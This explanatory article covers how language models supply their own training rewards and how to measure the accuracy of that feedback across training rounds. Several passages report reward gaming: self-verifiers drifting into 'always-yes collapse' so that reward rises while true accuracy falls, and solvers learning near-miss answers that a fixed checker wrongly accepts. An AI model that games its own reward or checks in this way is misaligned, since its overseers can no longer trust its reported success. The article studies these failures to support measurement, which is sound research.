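# Measuring the accuracy of self-generated feedback in reinforcement learning for language models

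## How a language model can supply its own reward

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each token from a probability distribution. After training a model to predict human-written text, developers commonly train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training adjusts its weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score usually comes from human raters or a program that has the correct answer, but it can also come from the model itself. Self-generated feedback is a model's reward, verdict or criticism of its own outputs. It is inexpensive and in principle needs no answer key, but it can be wrong. Training also changes the model that produces the feedback, not just the answers it evaluates.

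### Reinforcement learning with an answer key

Suppose a language model is given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408. When the model produces answers, it is called the solver, or the policy in the reinforcement-learning literature. It writes eight complete answers, known as rollouts. In five, it computes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and gets 408. In the other three, it miscalculates the second product as 58 and gets 398. A program compares each final answer with 408 and assigns a reward of 1 to the five correct rollouts and 0 to the three incorrect ones.

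The average reward is 0.625. Subtracting it from each rollout's reward gives that rollout's advantage, here +0.375 for a right answer and −0.625 for a wrong one. The update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, in proportion to the advantage. In the notation of *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), the weights θ move along the average of A(y) ∇ log π(y | x), where x is the prompt, y a rollout, π(y | x) the probability that the model assigns to it, and A(y) the advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm in many of the experiments on self-generated feedback, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives about +0.77 and −1.29 here. The advantages depend only on differences between rewards within the group. Hübotter,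 Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that if all the rollouts in a group, here eight, receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and learning on that prompt stalls.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer against a known solution. A verifier is whatever judges an answer, which can be a program like this one, another model, or the solver itself in a second role. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) credits RLVR with a central part in recent progress on reasoning.

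The known solutions are difficult to obtain. RLVR requires experts to write them for mathematics, and it requires thorough test suites and somewhere to run them for programming. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, see this as confining the method to carefully curated domains. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is motivated by the situation where a model already in use may meet questions from a new specialism that has neither labelled data nor a reliable verifier. Other tasks have no single right answer. For example, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft-SVeRL* that a response to a prompt with several requirements can meet most of them and fail one. He and colleagues add a longer-term worry that once models match or exceed specialists, people may be unable to say which answers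 are right. If people cannot supply an answer key, they cannot directly check the model's feedback either.

### Four kinds of self-generated feedback

**Majority vote.** A program takes the most common final answer among all the rollouts as a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct because the model's own outputs favour it. Rollouts that agree with the pseudo-label earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 64 rollouts per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Shafayat and colleagues' version, Self-Rewarded Training, recomputes the vote with the current model at every training step, so the labels can change as the model changes.

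On the multiplication problem, when five rollouts answer 408 and three answer 398, the rewards are the same as those the answer key would have given. If five had answered 398 and three 408, all eight rewards would be wrong, and the update would make 398 more probable and 408 less probable. The method also requires a program that can extract and match final answers, so it suits arithmetic but not most open-ended writing.

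A model can give **an explicit verdict or score** on one proposed answer to a problem. For example, it receives a second prompt containing "17 × 24" and "398" and replies that the answer is correct or incorrect. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task in this binary form. When the model judges its own answer, this is self-verification. Unlike a vote, which always produces a winner, judging each answer separately allows the model to reject all eight rollouts or accept all eight.

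A score allows finer distinctions. Dash and colleagues have a model break the prompt into a checklist and judge each item yes or no, and the fraction of yeses is the reward. For 17 × 24, the items might be whether the solution splits 24 into 20 and 4, computes 17 × 20 correctly, computes 17 × 4 correctly, and adds the two products correctly. A rollout that ends in 398 after one error passes three of the four and earns 0.75. Partial credit provides a training signal when no rollout is fully right, but it also rewards wrong answers.

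**The model's confidence in its own output.** No second prompt is necessary. What goes in is the set of probabilities that the model computed while writing the rollout, and what comes out is a single number. Zhao and colleagues use a quantity named self-certainty. At each position in the text it measures how far the model's distribution over the next token lies from a uniform one, and it then averages over positions:

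self-certainty = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ),

where n is the number of tokens in the rollout, pᵢ the model's distribution at position i, U the uniform distribution, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The scores then take the place of the answer key's rewards in GRPO. The premise is that models tend to be less confident where they lack knowledge, so that confidence goes along with correctness often enough to teach something.

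A toy case shows why the reward depends on that premise. Suppose the only possible next tokens after "17 × 4 =" were "6", which begins the correct answer, 68, and "5", which begins the wrong answer, 58. An even split between them scores 0, and a split of 90 to 10 scores about 0.51, whichever digit is more likely. Other confidence rewards use the entropy of the distribution or the probability of the whole sequence. He and colleagues group all of these as certainty-based rewards, separate from rewards based on agreement among rollouts.

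**Written criticism.** The model reads a problem and an answer and writes a comment on the answer, such as "17 × 4 is 68, not 58". In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), the verifier returns a verdict along with such a comment. If it rejects the answer, the solver reads the comment and writes a new answer. The cycle repeats until the verifier accepts an answer or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

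Training has to convert a written remark into a signal that can update the model's weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), describes one method, training on triples of problem, criticism and revised answer. Hübotter and colleagues use a more direct method. They keep the original rollout and recompute each token's probability with the feedback added to the prompt. If "5" had a probability of 0.6 after "17 × 4 =" and only 0.06 once the prompt includes the remark, the logarithm of the ratio 0.06/0.6 is about −2.3, and the update lowers that token's probability. Tokens whose probability does not change receive a value of zero. An ordinary reward, by contrast, penalises every token of the faulty rollout equally, including the correct first product.

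The feedback in the experiments of Hübotter and colleagues consisted of error messages from running code, or of another rollout that had already passed the check, so it was not self-generated. Even when a model writes its own criticism, it has often been given the correct answer. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026), the model diagnoses its failed attempts at science questions, but its prompt includes the letter of the correct option. Explaining why a known wrong answer is wrong is easier than noticing the error unaided, and accuracy on the first task is weak evidence of accuracy on the second.

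### The bootstrapping question

This training proceeds in rounds. At round t, the model has answer accuracy a(t), the share of its answers that are correct, and feedback accuracy f(t). In the simplest version, f(t) is the share of its rewards or verdicts that match those of an oracle, a trusted check against the true answer. Training on this feedback produces a new model with answer accuracy a(t+1) and feedback accuracy f(t+1). The bootstrapping question is whether f(t+1) exceeds f(t).

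*RemoteZero* (2026), a method for training a model to locate regions in geospatial images, is an unusually clean example of this structure. An external verifier supplies the feedback for the initial model. In each later round, the developers freeze a copy of the previous round's model as the verifier and train a second copy on its feedback. The trained copy then becomes the next verifier. In majority-vote training, a round can be as short as a single update. In both cases, f(t+1) refers to the new model's feedback on its own answers, which differ from the answers that the old feedback judged. Dash and colleagues stress that a verifier that is well calibrated on a fixed test set may still misjudge what the current solver writes.

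The same weights produce the answers and the feedback, so knowledge that improves one might improve the other. But the answers and feedback also share errors, and Tayal and colleagues warn that a model that judges its own answers may amplify its systematic biases. Experiments have produced three outcomes.

- **Both rise.** When Zuo and colleagues trained a small mathematics model by majority vote on competition problems, the accuracy of single answers and the accuracy of the vote climbed together, so later rounds trained on better labels than earlier ones.
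- **The solver rises while the feedback stands still.** Chen and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and found that its answers improved while its ability to verify them did not. Their training used an answer key, so the result concerns the step from a better solver to better feedback and not a closed loop.
- **The reward rises while both fall.** He and colleagues continued majority-vote training past its early gains. The share of votes in agreement kept growing, while the rewards matched the truth less often and test accuracy declined. This stage, at which the self-assigned reward keeps rising and true accuracy falls, is collapse.

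Collapse is possible because a self-assigned reward never measures correctness itself. Majority voting, for example, measures agreement among the model's responses. Shafayat and colleagues observe that a model would earn the maximum reward under majority voting if it gave the same response to every prompt.

Verdicts have a corresponding weakness. With a fixed external verifier, the solver can raise its reward only by writing answers that the verifier would already accept. When solver and verifier share weights, the average reward can also rise because the verifier has become more lenient. Suppose that on the multiplication problem the verifier at first accepts the five correct rollouts and later accepts all eight. The average reward rises from 0.625 to 1 with no additional correct answers, and the problem no longer provides a training signal because every rollout earns the same reward. Dash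 and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. In their unprotected run, the measured reward rose while the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark that uses programs to check whether instructions were followed, fell from 73.9 per cent to 55.1 per cent by step 400. Scores can also inflate without any change to the weights. When Wu and Raghunathan had an untrained verifier and a solver revise answers over many rounds, the verifier's scores rose while accuracy stagnated.

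A benchmark score avoids that problem because it comes from an outside check, but it measures a(t), not f(t). Feedback that is right somewhat more often than wrong can improve the solver for several rounds without becoming more accurate. Some gains also depend little on the feedback's accuracy. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained one base model on mathematics with the confidence reward. The model at first wrote repetitive text and scored 0 per cent on a programming benchmark, but it reached 9.9 per cent after learning to write coherent reasoning and well-structured code.

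He et al. trained a model with a confidence reward on six mathematics problems, one at a time, choosing problems for which the rollout with the highest reward was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set still changed from wrong to right. Two selected test problems cannot show how common this effect is, but they do show that a model can improve on feedback that is mostly false. A rising test score therefore does not establish that the feedback was accurate or that it is becoming more accurate.

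## Measuring a verifier at one point in training

To measure the feedback itself, researchers sample answers from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. They collect the model's verdict on each answer and compare the verdicts with an oracle, which must stay outside the training loop. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses a "hidden anchor", an exact-match check of final answers against held-out solutions. The anchor never appears in the judge's prompt or contributes to the reward.

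### Verdict against truth

Suppose a checkpoint writes 1,000 answers, of which the oracle marks 200 as correct, and the verifier then judges all of them.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 180 | 480 |
| Verifier rejects | 20 | 320 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, 180/200 = 0.90. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 480/800 = 0.60. If a is the solver's accuracy, here 0.2, the share of all answers that the verifier accepts is

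s = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR = 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.66.

Five other measures come from the same four counts. Raw accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the oracle. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Youden's J, an index from medical diagnostics, is TPR − FPR. Zhou defines the judge–truth gap as the share of answers that the verifier accepts minus the share that are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced verifier gain, which is precision minus the solver's accuracy.

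If a better solver writes 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct, and the verifier's TPR and FPR stay the same, the verifier accepts 540 correct answers and 240 wrong ones.

| Measure | Formula | 200 correct | 600 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | TPR − FPR | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Raw accuracy | a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − FPR) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Precision | a × TPR / s | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Verifier gain | precision − a | 0.07 | 0.09 |
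| Judge–truth gap | s − a | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Raw accuracy rises by 20 points although the lenient verifier has not changed. This happens because it judges 90 per cent of correct answers correctly but only 40 per cent of wrong ones, and the second batch has more correct answers. For a strict verifier with a TPR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0.1, J is again 0.30, but raw accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60 as the solver improves. Raw accuracy is the simplest version of f(t) in the bootstrapping question, and here it would give a false yes for the lenient verifier and a false no for the strict one.

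Other common scores have the same defect. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, rises from 0.42 to 0.78 in the example. A verifier that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.75 on the second batch, because the formula leaves out rejected wrong answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for chance, doubles from 0.16 to 0.32.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J for this reason, or balanced accuracy, which is the mean of TPR and 1 − FPR and equals (J + 1)/2. They also explain that, if TPR and FPR stay fixed, the share of answers the verifier accepts changes by J times the change in the solver's true accuracy. In the example, true accuracy rises by 0.40 but the acceptance rate rises by only 0.12, from 0.66 to 0.78. In 100,000 simulated cases, Collot and colleagues chose one of three judges to rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy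 found the judge that ranked the models best in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent for raw accuracy and 62 per cent for F1.

J gives the rate at which a verifier rejects correct answers the same weight as the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, which may not suit every use. In one example, 8.3 per cent of 1,000 responses violate a policy. Judge A flags 76 per cent of the violations and 15 per cent of the acceptable responses, while judge B flags 57 per cent and 8 per cent. A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, but a response that B flags is more likely to be a real violation than one that A flags.

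J does not depend on how many of the solver's answers are wrong, but it can depend on the kind of errors the solver makes. If a new solver's errors are harder to spot, FPR rises and J falls even when the verifier's weights are frozen. Collot and colleagues assume stable error rates across the models they compare, and they note that a judge's preference for text from related models would break this assumption. This concern applies to self-verification, where the solver and verifier are as closely related as possible.

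The estimate of J also has sampling error. If the 1,000 answers are independent, its standard error in the first batch is about 0.03. If the solver gets 980 right, only 20 wrong answers remain for estimating FPR, and the standard error of FPR alone is 0.11. Answers to the same problem tend to share errors, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### How far the pass rate overstates accuracy

The judge–truth gap follows from the acceptance rate in one step. Subtracting a from s gives

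gap = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR).

The first term is the share of all answers that the verifier wrongly accepts, and the last is the share that it wrongly rejects. In the first batch they are 0.48 and 0.02, a difference of 0.46. In the second they are 0.24 and 0.06, a difference of 0.18.

Zhou points out that the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, because FPR cannot exceed 1. The gap is therefore at most 0.8 for a solver with 20 per cent accuracy and at most 0.1 for one with 90 per cent accuracy, so a small gap from a strong solver is weak evidence of a good verifier. The gap can also be negative. In Zhou's test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were true.

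A useless verifier can have a gap of zero. Suppose a fifth of all answers are correct and the verifier accepts a random fifth. Its false acceptances and false rejections are equal in number, so they cancel and the gap is zero, but J is also zero. The gap measures inflation of the reward, so J is also needed to show whether the verdicts carry any information.

### What filtering can add

Verifier gain has a practical interpretation. Suppose a system samples answers from the solver until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the verifier's precision, so the gain is the improvement over taking the first answer. Rearranging the formula shows how it relates to J:

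gain = a × (1 − a) × J / s.

The gain has the same sign as J, but its size also depends on how often the verifier accepts answers. On the first batch, the strict verifier accepts only 16 per cent of answers, and half of those are correct. Its gain is 0.30, about four times the lenient verifier's 0.07, even though both have the same J. The sign of J also matters during training, where *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that noisy rewards raise accuracy only when J is positive.

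Strictness has a price in samples. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact success rate when a solver writes N answers to a problem and the system submits a random one of those that the verifier accepts:

success after N samples = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The formula treats the answers to a given problem as independent and counts the problem as a failure if the verifier accepts none of them. At 20 per cent solver accuracy, the lenient verifier yields 0.18 with one sample, 0.24 with two and 0.27 with five, and more samples add almost nothing. The strict verifier yields 0.08 with one sample, 0.29 with five and 0.48 with twenty.

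Lu and colleagues tested whether the gain predicts real improvements. They used the same 12 models as solvers and verifiers, and let each solver retry until the verifier it was paired with accepted an answer. If the verifier never accepted one, they kept the last answer. The predicted and measured improvements correlated more strongly with ten attempts allowed than with three, as expected, because the gain is defined in the limit of unlimited attempts.

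These calculations assume the same accuracy on every problem, but accuracy varies between problems. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96 per cent of the time. The solve rates measured for each problem give 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

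### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a measure that takes this variation into account. Let f(y | x) be the probability that the solver f writes answer y to problem x, and let u(x, y) be the score that a verifier g gives that answer. A weighting function w turns each score into a weight of zero or more. Reweighting the answers to each problem produces a new distribution,

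f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(u(x, y)),

and the generation–verification gap is the resulting change in average accuracy:

gap(f, g) = accuracy(f_w) − accuracy(f).

In self-verification, f and g are the same model. If w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, reweighting just discards the rejected answers. If w grows exponentially with the score, f_w is the ideal result of reinforcement learning on that score with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

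When all problems are equally hard, discarding rejected answers gives a generation–verification gap equal to the verifier gain, 0.07 in the first batch. The two can differ when some problems are harder than others. Suppose the 1,000 answers are ten answers to each of 100 problems, and the solver gets all ten right on 20 problems and all ten wrong on the other 80. The table of verdicts, J and the pooled verifier gain are unchanged, but the generation–verification gap is zero because no choice among ten wrong answers produces a right one. In group-based training, any differences in reward among those ten answers would be noise. Unlike J, the generation–verification gap depends on whether right and wrong answers occur on the same problem.

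The measured gap also depends on the rule for selecting answers by their scores. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from a range of models and had each model judge every answer once. In one method, the score was the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct". For Qwen-1.5 14B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, keeping answers that scored at least 0.7 raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. A threshold of 0.8 instead lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and keeping roughly the top fifth of answers to each problem lowered it by 5.6.

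A solver that is already 99 per cent accurate can gain only one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides each problem's improvement by the improvement still possible. The relative gap can also change as the solver improves, even if TPR and FPR stay the same. In the running example, with equally hard problems, it rises from 0.09 to 0.23.

The version in the appendix of Shafayat and colleagues replaces reweighting with a single choice. A selector looks at n answers to a problem and picks one. The generation–verification gap is positive if

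accuracy of the selected answer > accuracy of a single sampled answer.

A majority vote counts as a selector because the selector sees all n answers together, and the answer it selects is then the pseudo-label. Suppose three of eight rollouts on 17 × 24 give the correct answer, 408. The vote picks 408 if the other five give five different wrong answers, but it picks 398 if all five give 398. Single-answer accuracy is 0.375 in both cases. Best-of-n accuracy depends on how the errors cluster, which the TPR and FPR of separate verdicts on individual answers do not measure.

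### Scores and preferences

When a verifier gives graded scores, TPR, FPR and J depend on the threshold for acceptance. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common summary that needs no threshold. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. AUROC is therefore a pairwise accuracy. A verifier that scores at random gets 0.5, and one that scores every correct answer above every wrong one gets 1. For yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, which is 0.65 in the running example.

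The pairs should come from the same problem if the scores will be used as rewards, because group-based training compares answers to one prompt. Pooling pairs across problems can overstate the verifier's accuracy, because it gets credit for scoring answers to easy problems higher. Iyengar found that a verifier of code patches had an AUROC of 0.79 over all pairs and 0.75 within problems on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

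A verifier's average ordering of answers also doesn't determine whether its top-scored answer is correct. Suppose two of ten answers are correct, and the verifier scores one of them 0.99 and the other 0.10, while the eight wrong answers score between 0.5 and 0.6. AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and J at a threshold of 0.4 is −0.5, yet picking the highest-scored answer gives a correct one. Iyengar shows that, in general, the success of this rule with many samples depends on precision at the very top of the score range, not on average precision among accepted answers.

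Some verifiers compare two answers and choose the better one. If each test pair contains one correct answer and one wrong one, random choice is right half the time, which avoids the base-rate problem of raw accuracy. The order of the answers can still bias the result. When Song and colleagues ran knockout tournaments between answers, models preferred the first of the two with an average probability of 0.56, a bias they judged not to be critical. These verifiers also choose a winner when both answers are wrong, so their choice does not show whether either answer should be accepted.

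When quality comes in degrees, such as the share of a checklist that an answer satisfies, a rank correlation measures how closely the verifier's ranking of answers matches a reference ranking. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If a verifier ranks four answers and swaps only the middle two, five of the six pairs are right and tau is 0.67. The reference ranking has to be trustworthy for tau to measure accuracy. Collot and colleagues caution that correlation with human ratings measures agreement with another rater rather than accuracy.

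Adding 0.1 to every score changes neither these rankings nor the advantages in a group. But it affects calibration, which is how closely the scores match the frequency of correct answers. If a verifier is calibrated, 80 per cent of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between mean score and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by score, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each answer's score and its correctness, coded as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* computes both on the answers the verifier selects, which are the relevant ones when users see only those.

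Calibration and discrimination are largely independent. A verifier that scores every answer 0.2 is perfectly calibrated on the first batch but cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A calibrated verifier also becomes miscalibrated as the solver changes. On the first batch, the running verifier would be calibrated if it scored accepted answers 0.27 and rejected ones 0.06. On the second batch, 69 per cent of the accepted answers and 27 per cent of the rejected ones are correct, so the same scores have a calibration error of 0.37, although J and AUROC are unchanged.

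### Written criticism

A comment such as "17 × 4 is 68, not 58" contains a verdict, a diagnosis and an implied instruction, and any one of them can be wrong when the others are right.

A comment's verdict goes into the two-by-two table like any other, but checking its diagnosis requires a more detailed oracle. If an answer of 398 to 17 × 24 comes from miscalculating 17 × 4, a comment that rejects it because "17 × 20 is 350" gives the right verdict but identifies the wrong error. A suitable measure is the share of rejected wrong answers for which the stated error matches one that a person or program has found in the reasoning. Checking only the final answer cannot provide this measure, and it can penalise good criticism. If two slips cancel and the solution still ends in 408, a comment that rejects it for one of those slips counts as a false rejection.

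The third measure is whether a revision made from the comment improves the answer. If r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and d the share of correct answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × r − a × d.

Suppose the solver revises only the answers that the running verifier rejects, and that it corrects a quarter of the wrong ones and spoils half of the correct ones. The quality of the criticism is the same in both batches, but the gain in accuracy differs. In the first batch the solver corrects 80 answers and spoils 10, which raises accuracy from 0.20 to 0.27. In the second it corrects 40 and spoils 30, which raises accuracy only from 0.60 to 0.61.

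A second attempt can succeed without the comment, so the measurement needs a control in which the solver tries again without seeing it. If all problems in the first batch are equally hard, fresh attempts at the 340 rejected answers would be right 20 per cent of the time. They would correct 64 wrong answers and replace 16 right ones with wrong ones, a net gain of 48. Revision gained a net 70 answers, so only 22 of those would be attributable to the content of the comments. This figure still combines the critic's skill with the solver's ability to act on criticism, since an accurate comment does not help a solver that cannot carry out the correction.

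### Which measure answers which question

The last column assumes that TPR, FPR and the distributions of scores for right and wrong answers stay fixed.

| Question | Measure | Changes with solver accuracy alone? |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the verifier accept correct answers, and wrong ones? | TPR and FPR | No |
| How well does it separate right from wrong at its current threshold? | Youden's J or balanced accuracy | No |
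| What share of verdicts on this batch is right? | Raw accuracy | Yes, unless TPR = 1 − FPR |
| How likely is an accepted answer to be correct? | Precision | Yes |
| How far does the pass rate overstate true accuracy? | Judge–truth gap | Yes |
| How much more accurate are accepted answers than all answers? | Verifier gain | Yes |
| How much does reweighting answers to the same problem help? | Generation–verification gap | Yes |
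| How often is the answer selected from n correct? | Best-of-n accuracy | Yes |
| Do correct answers outscore wrong ones on the same problem? | Within-problem AUROC or pairwise accuracy | No |
| Are answers of graded quality in the right order? | Rank correlation | It can |
| Do scores match the frequency of correct answers? | Expected calibration error, Brier score | Yes |
| Does the criticism identify the real error? | Share of stated errors that match located errors | Not if the kinds of error stay the same |
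| Does the criticism help the solver? | Accuracy after revision minus accuracy after a second attempt without the comment | Yes |

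## Measuring change across training rounds

Measuring J at every checkpoint is not enough to answer the bootstrapping question if each checkpoint judges only its own current answers, because both the verifier and the answers change between measurements. J can fall because the verifier got worse or because the solver's remaining errors became harder to detect.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of decimal numbers, using a program as the verifier that also accepted wrong answers close to the true value. Although the program did not change, its FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 because the models learned to write near misses. Verifiers that are language models show the same effect. Zhou froze a judge and found that its FPR rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a later policy's answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a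 review of 58 studies, cite a verifier that rejected 68 per cent of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong one's.

The confusion can also make the verifier look better than it is. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) had small models select the best of several of their own answers, then trained the models on the selections. They scored the verifier by the quality of the answers selected at each epoch, and its score rose along with the solver's accuracy. Phi-4-mini's solver accuracy on MATH rose from 30 to 45 per cent, so a verifier that selected answers at random would have shown the same 15-point rise.

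### The checkpoint grid

The remedy is to vary the verifier and the answers separately.

1. Save checkpoints during training, including the model before training.
2. Have each checkpoint answer the same held-out problems, and store the answers.
3. Label every stored answer with the oracle.
4. Have each checkpoint judge every stored answer, including those of the other checkpoints.
5. Compute TPR, FPR and J for each combination of verifier and answer set.

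This invented example has one old and one new checkpoint:

| J (invented values) | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old verifier | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| New verifier | 0.45 | 0.28 |

The verifier improved between checkpoints, but the answers became harder to judge by slightly more. Comparing verifiers on the same answers (within a column), the new verifier's J is higher by 0.15 on the old answers and 0.13 on the new ones. Comparing answers under the same verifier (within a row), J is lower on the new answers by 0.15 for the old verifier and 0.17 for the new one. A researcher who tested each checkpoint only on its own answers would see just the diagonal, where J falls from 0.30 to 0.28, and would conclude that little had changed.

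The diagonal still matters because it gives the accuracy of the feedback that each round trains on. Here f(t+1) does not exceed f(t), so feedback did not improve in the strict sense of the bootstrapping question. The grid shows why, and also shows what would have happened if the verifier had been frozen. The old verifier has a J of only 0.15 on the new answers, so updating it nearly doubled the J of the next round's rewards. If the new verifier had gained 0.15 on the old answers and nothing on the new ones, its extra skill would not extend to the errors the model now makes.

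A full grid, which applies every checkpoint's verifier to every checkpoint's answers, grows with the square of the number of checkpoints. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) evaluates 16 checkpoints of one model on the same 76 tasks with the same scoring, to separate the effect of the checkpoint from the effect of the tasks. A full grid over 16 checkpoints would have 256 cells and, with 500 answers per checkpoint, would need 8,000 answers and 128,000 verdicts. A smaller design computes only the diagonal, one row and one column, which is 46 cells. The row applies the initial verifier to every answer set, and the column applies every verifier to one fixed set. Chen and colleagues used such a fixed set, written by another model. The column alone can mislead because a verifier may improve at catching errors that the current solver no longer makes.

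### How large a change the data can show

The standard error of J combines the uncertainty in its two rates. With n₊ correct and n₋ wrong answers, all independent,

SE(J) = √[TPR(1 − TPR)/n₊ + FPR(1 − FPR)/n₋].

With 100 correct and 400 wrong answers, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.6, the standard error of J is √(0.0009 + 0.0006) ≈ 0.039. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so J is 0.30 ± 0.08, and a change of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from sampling error. When two batches of this size are compared, both estimates contribute error, and the interval for the difference widens to about ±0.11. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 460 correct and 1,840 wrong answers per batch, and even then the study would detect a true change of 0.05 only about half the time.

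Two verifiers in the same column judge the same answers, so they can be compared more precisely. Suppose that, out of 400 wrong answers, the new verifier rejects 60 that the old one accepted and accepts 20 that the old one rejected. FPR falls by 0.10. Treating the two sets of verdicts as independent gives an interval of ±0.07 for that change, but counting only the 80 disagreements gives ±0.04.

These intervals are too narrow when several answers come from the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures across eight rollouts on the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, the interval of ±0.08 could widen to as much as ±0.16. Resampling whole problems instead of individual answers accounts for this. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) does so with 20,000 resamples to compare training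 methods on the same problems at every checkpoint. It also compares all the methods at one shared checkpoint, which avoids choosing the luckiest checkpoint for each.

### Other safeguards

| Safeguard | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| An answer key that training never uses | Mistaking success at satisfying the check for correctness |
| Equal numbers of right and wrong answers | Raw accuracy that moves with the solver, and a poor estimate of J when right or wrong answers are rare |
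| Strata by difficulty | Mistaking a new mix of problems for a change in the verifier |
| Fixed prompts and thresholds | Mistaking better formatting or greater leniency for better judgement |
| A control run rewarded by the oracle | Blaming the feedback for a limit of the task or the algorithm |
| A control run with random reward | Crediting the feedback with gains that require no information |
| Several seeds | Taking one unusual run for the typical result |
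| Runs long enough to show collapse | Reporting an early rise as the final outcome |

Zhou's hidden anchor is an example of the first safeguard. A key kept out of training can still contain errors, however, and these can make the verifier seem to get worse. On MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 MATH problems, Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers, typically because it treated equivalent forms such as "0.5" and "1/2" as different. Suppose an oracle rejects a tenth of correct answers, while the verifier has a constant TPR of 0.9 and FPR of 0.6. If a solver gives 500 answers with 20 per cent accuracy, the oracle labels 10 correct answers as wrong, along with the 400 that are wrong, and the measured J is 0.29. At 90 per cent accuracy, it labels 45 correct answers as wrong, along with only 50 that are wrong. The verifier accepts most of those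 45, so its measured FPR rises to 0.74 and J drops to 0.16.

Balancing the batches keeps the precision of J similar from one checkpoint to the next. With 20 correct answers and 480 wrong ones, the interval in the earlier calculation would be ±0.14, compared with ±0.07 for 250 of each. As with AUROC, the correct and wrong answers should come from the same problems where possible.

As a solver improves, its remaining errors tend to come from harder problems, which can change a verifier's overall false positive rate (FPR) even if its FPR at each difficulty level stays the same. Suppose the FPR is 0.4 on easy problems and 0.8 on hard ones. If the wrong answers are half easy and half hard, the overall FPR is 0.60. If the new solver makes only a tenth of its errors on easy problems, the overall FPR rises to 0.76. Dividing problems into strata by difficulty and applying the original half-and-half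 weights to both checkpoints removes this effect. Correct answers should also be stratified, because the rate at which a verifier rejects them can vary with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent in the easiest quarter. The strata should come from a fixed source, such as the initial model's solve rates, because strata based on current solve rates would shift during training.

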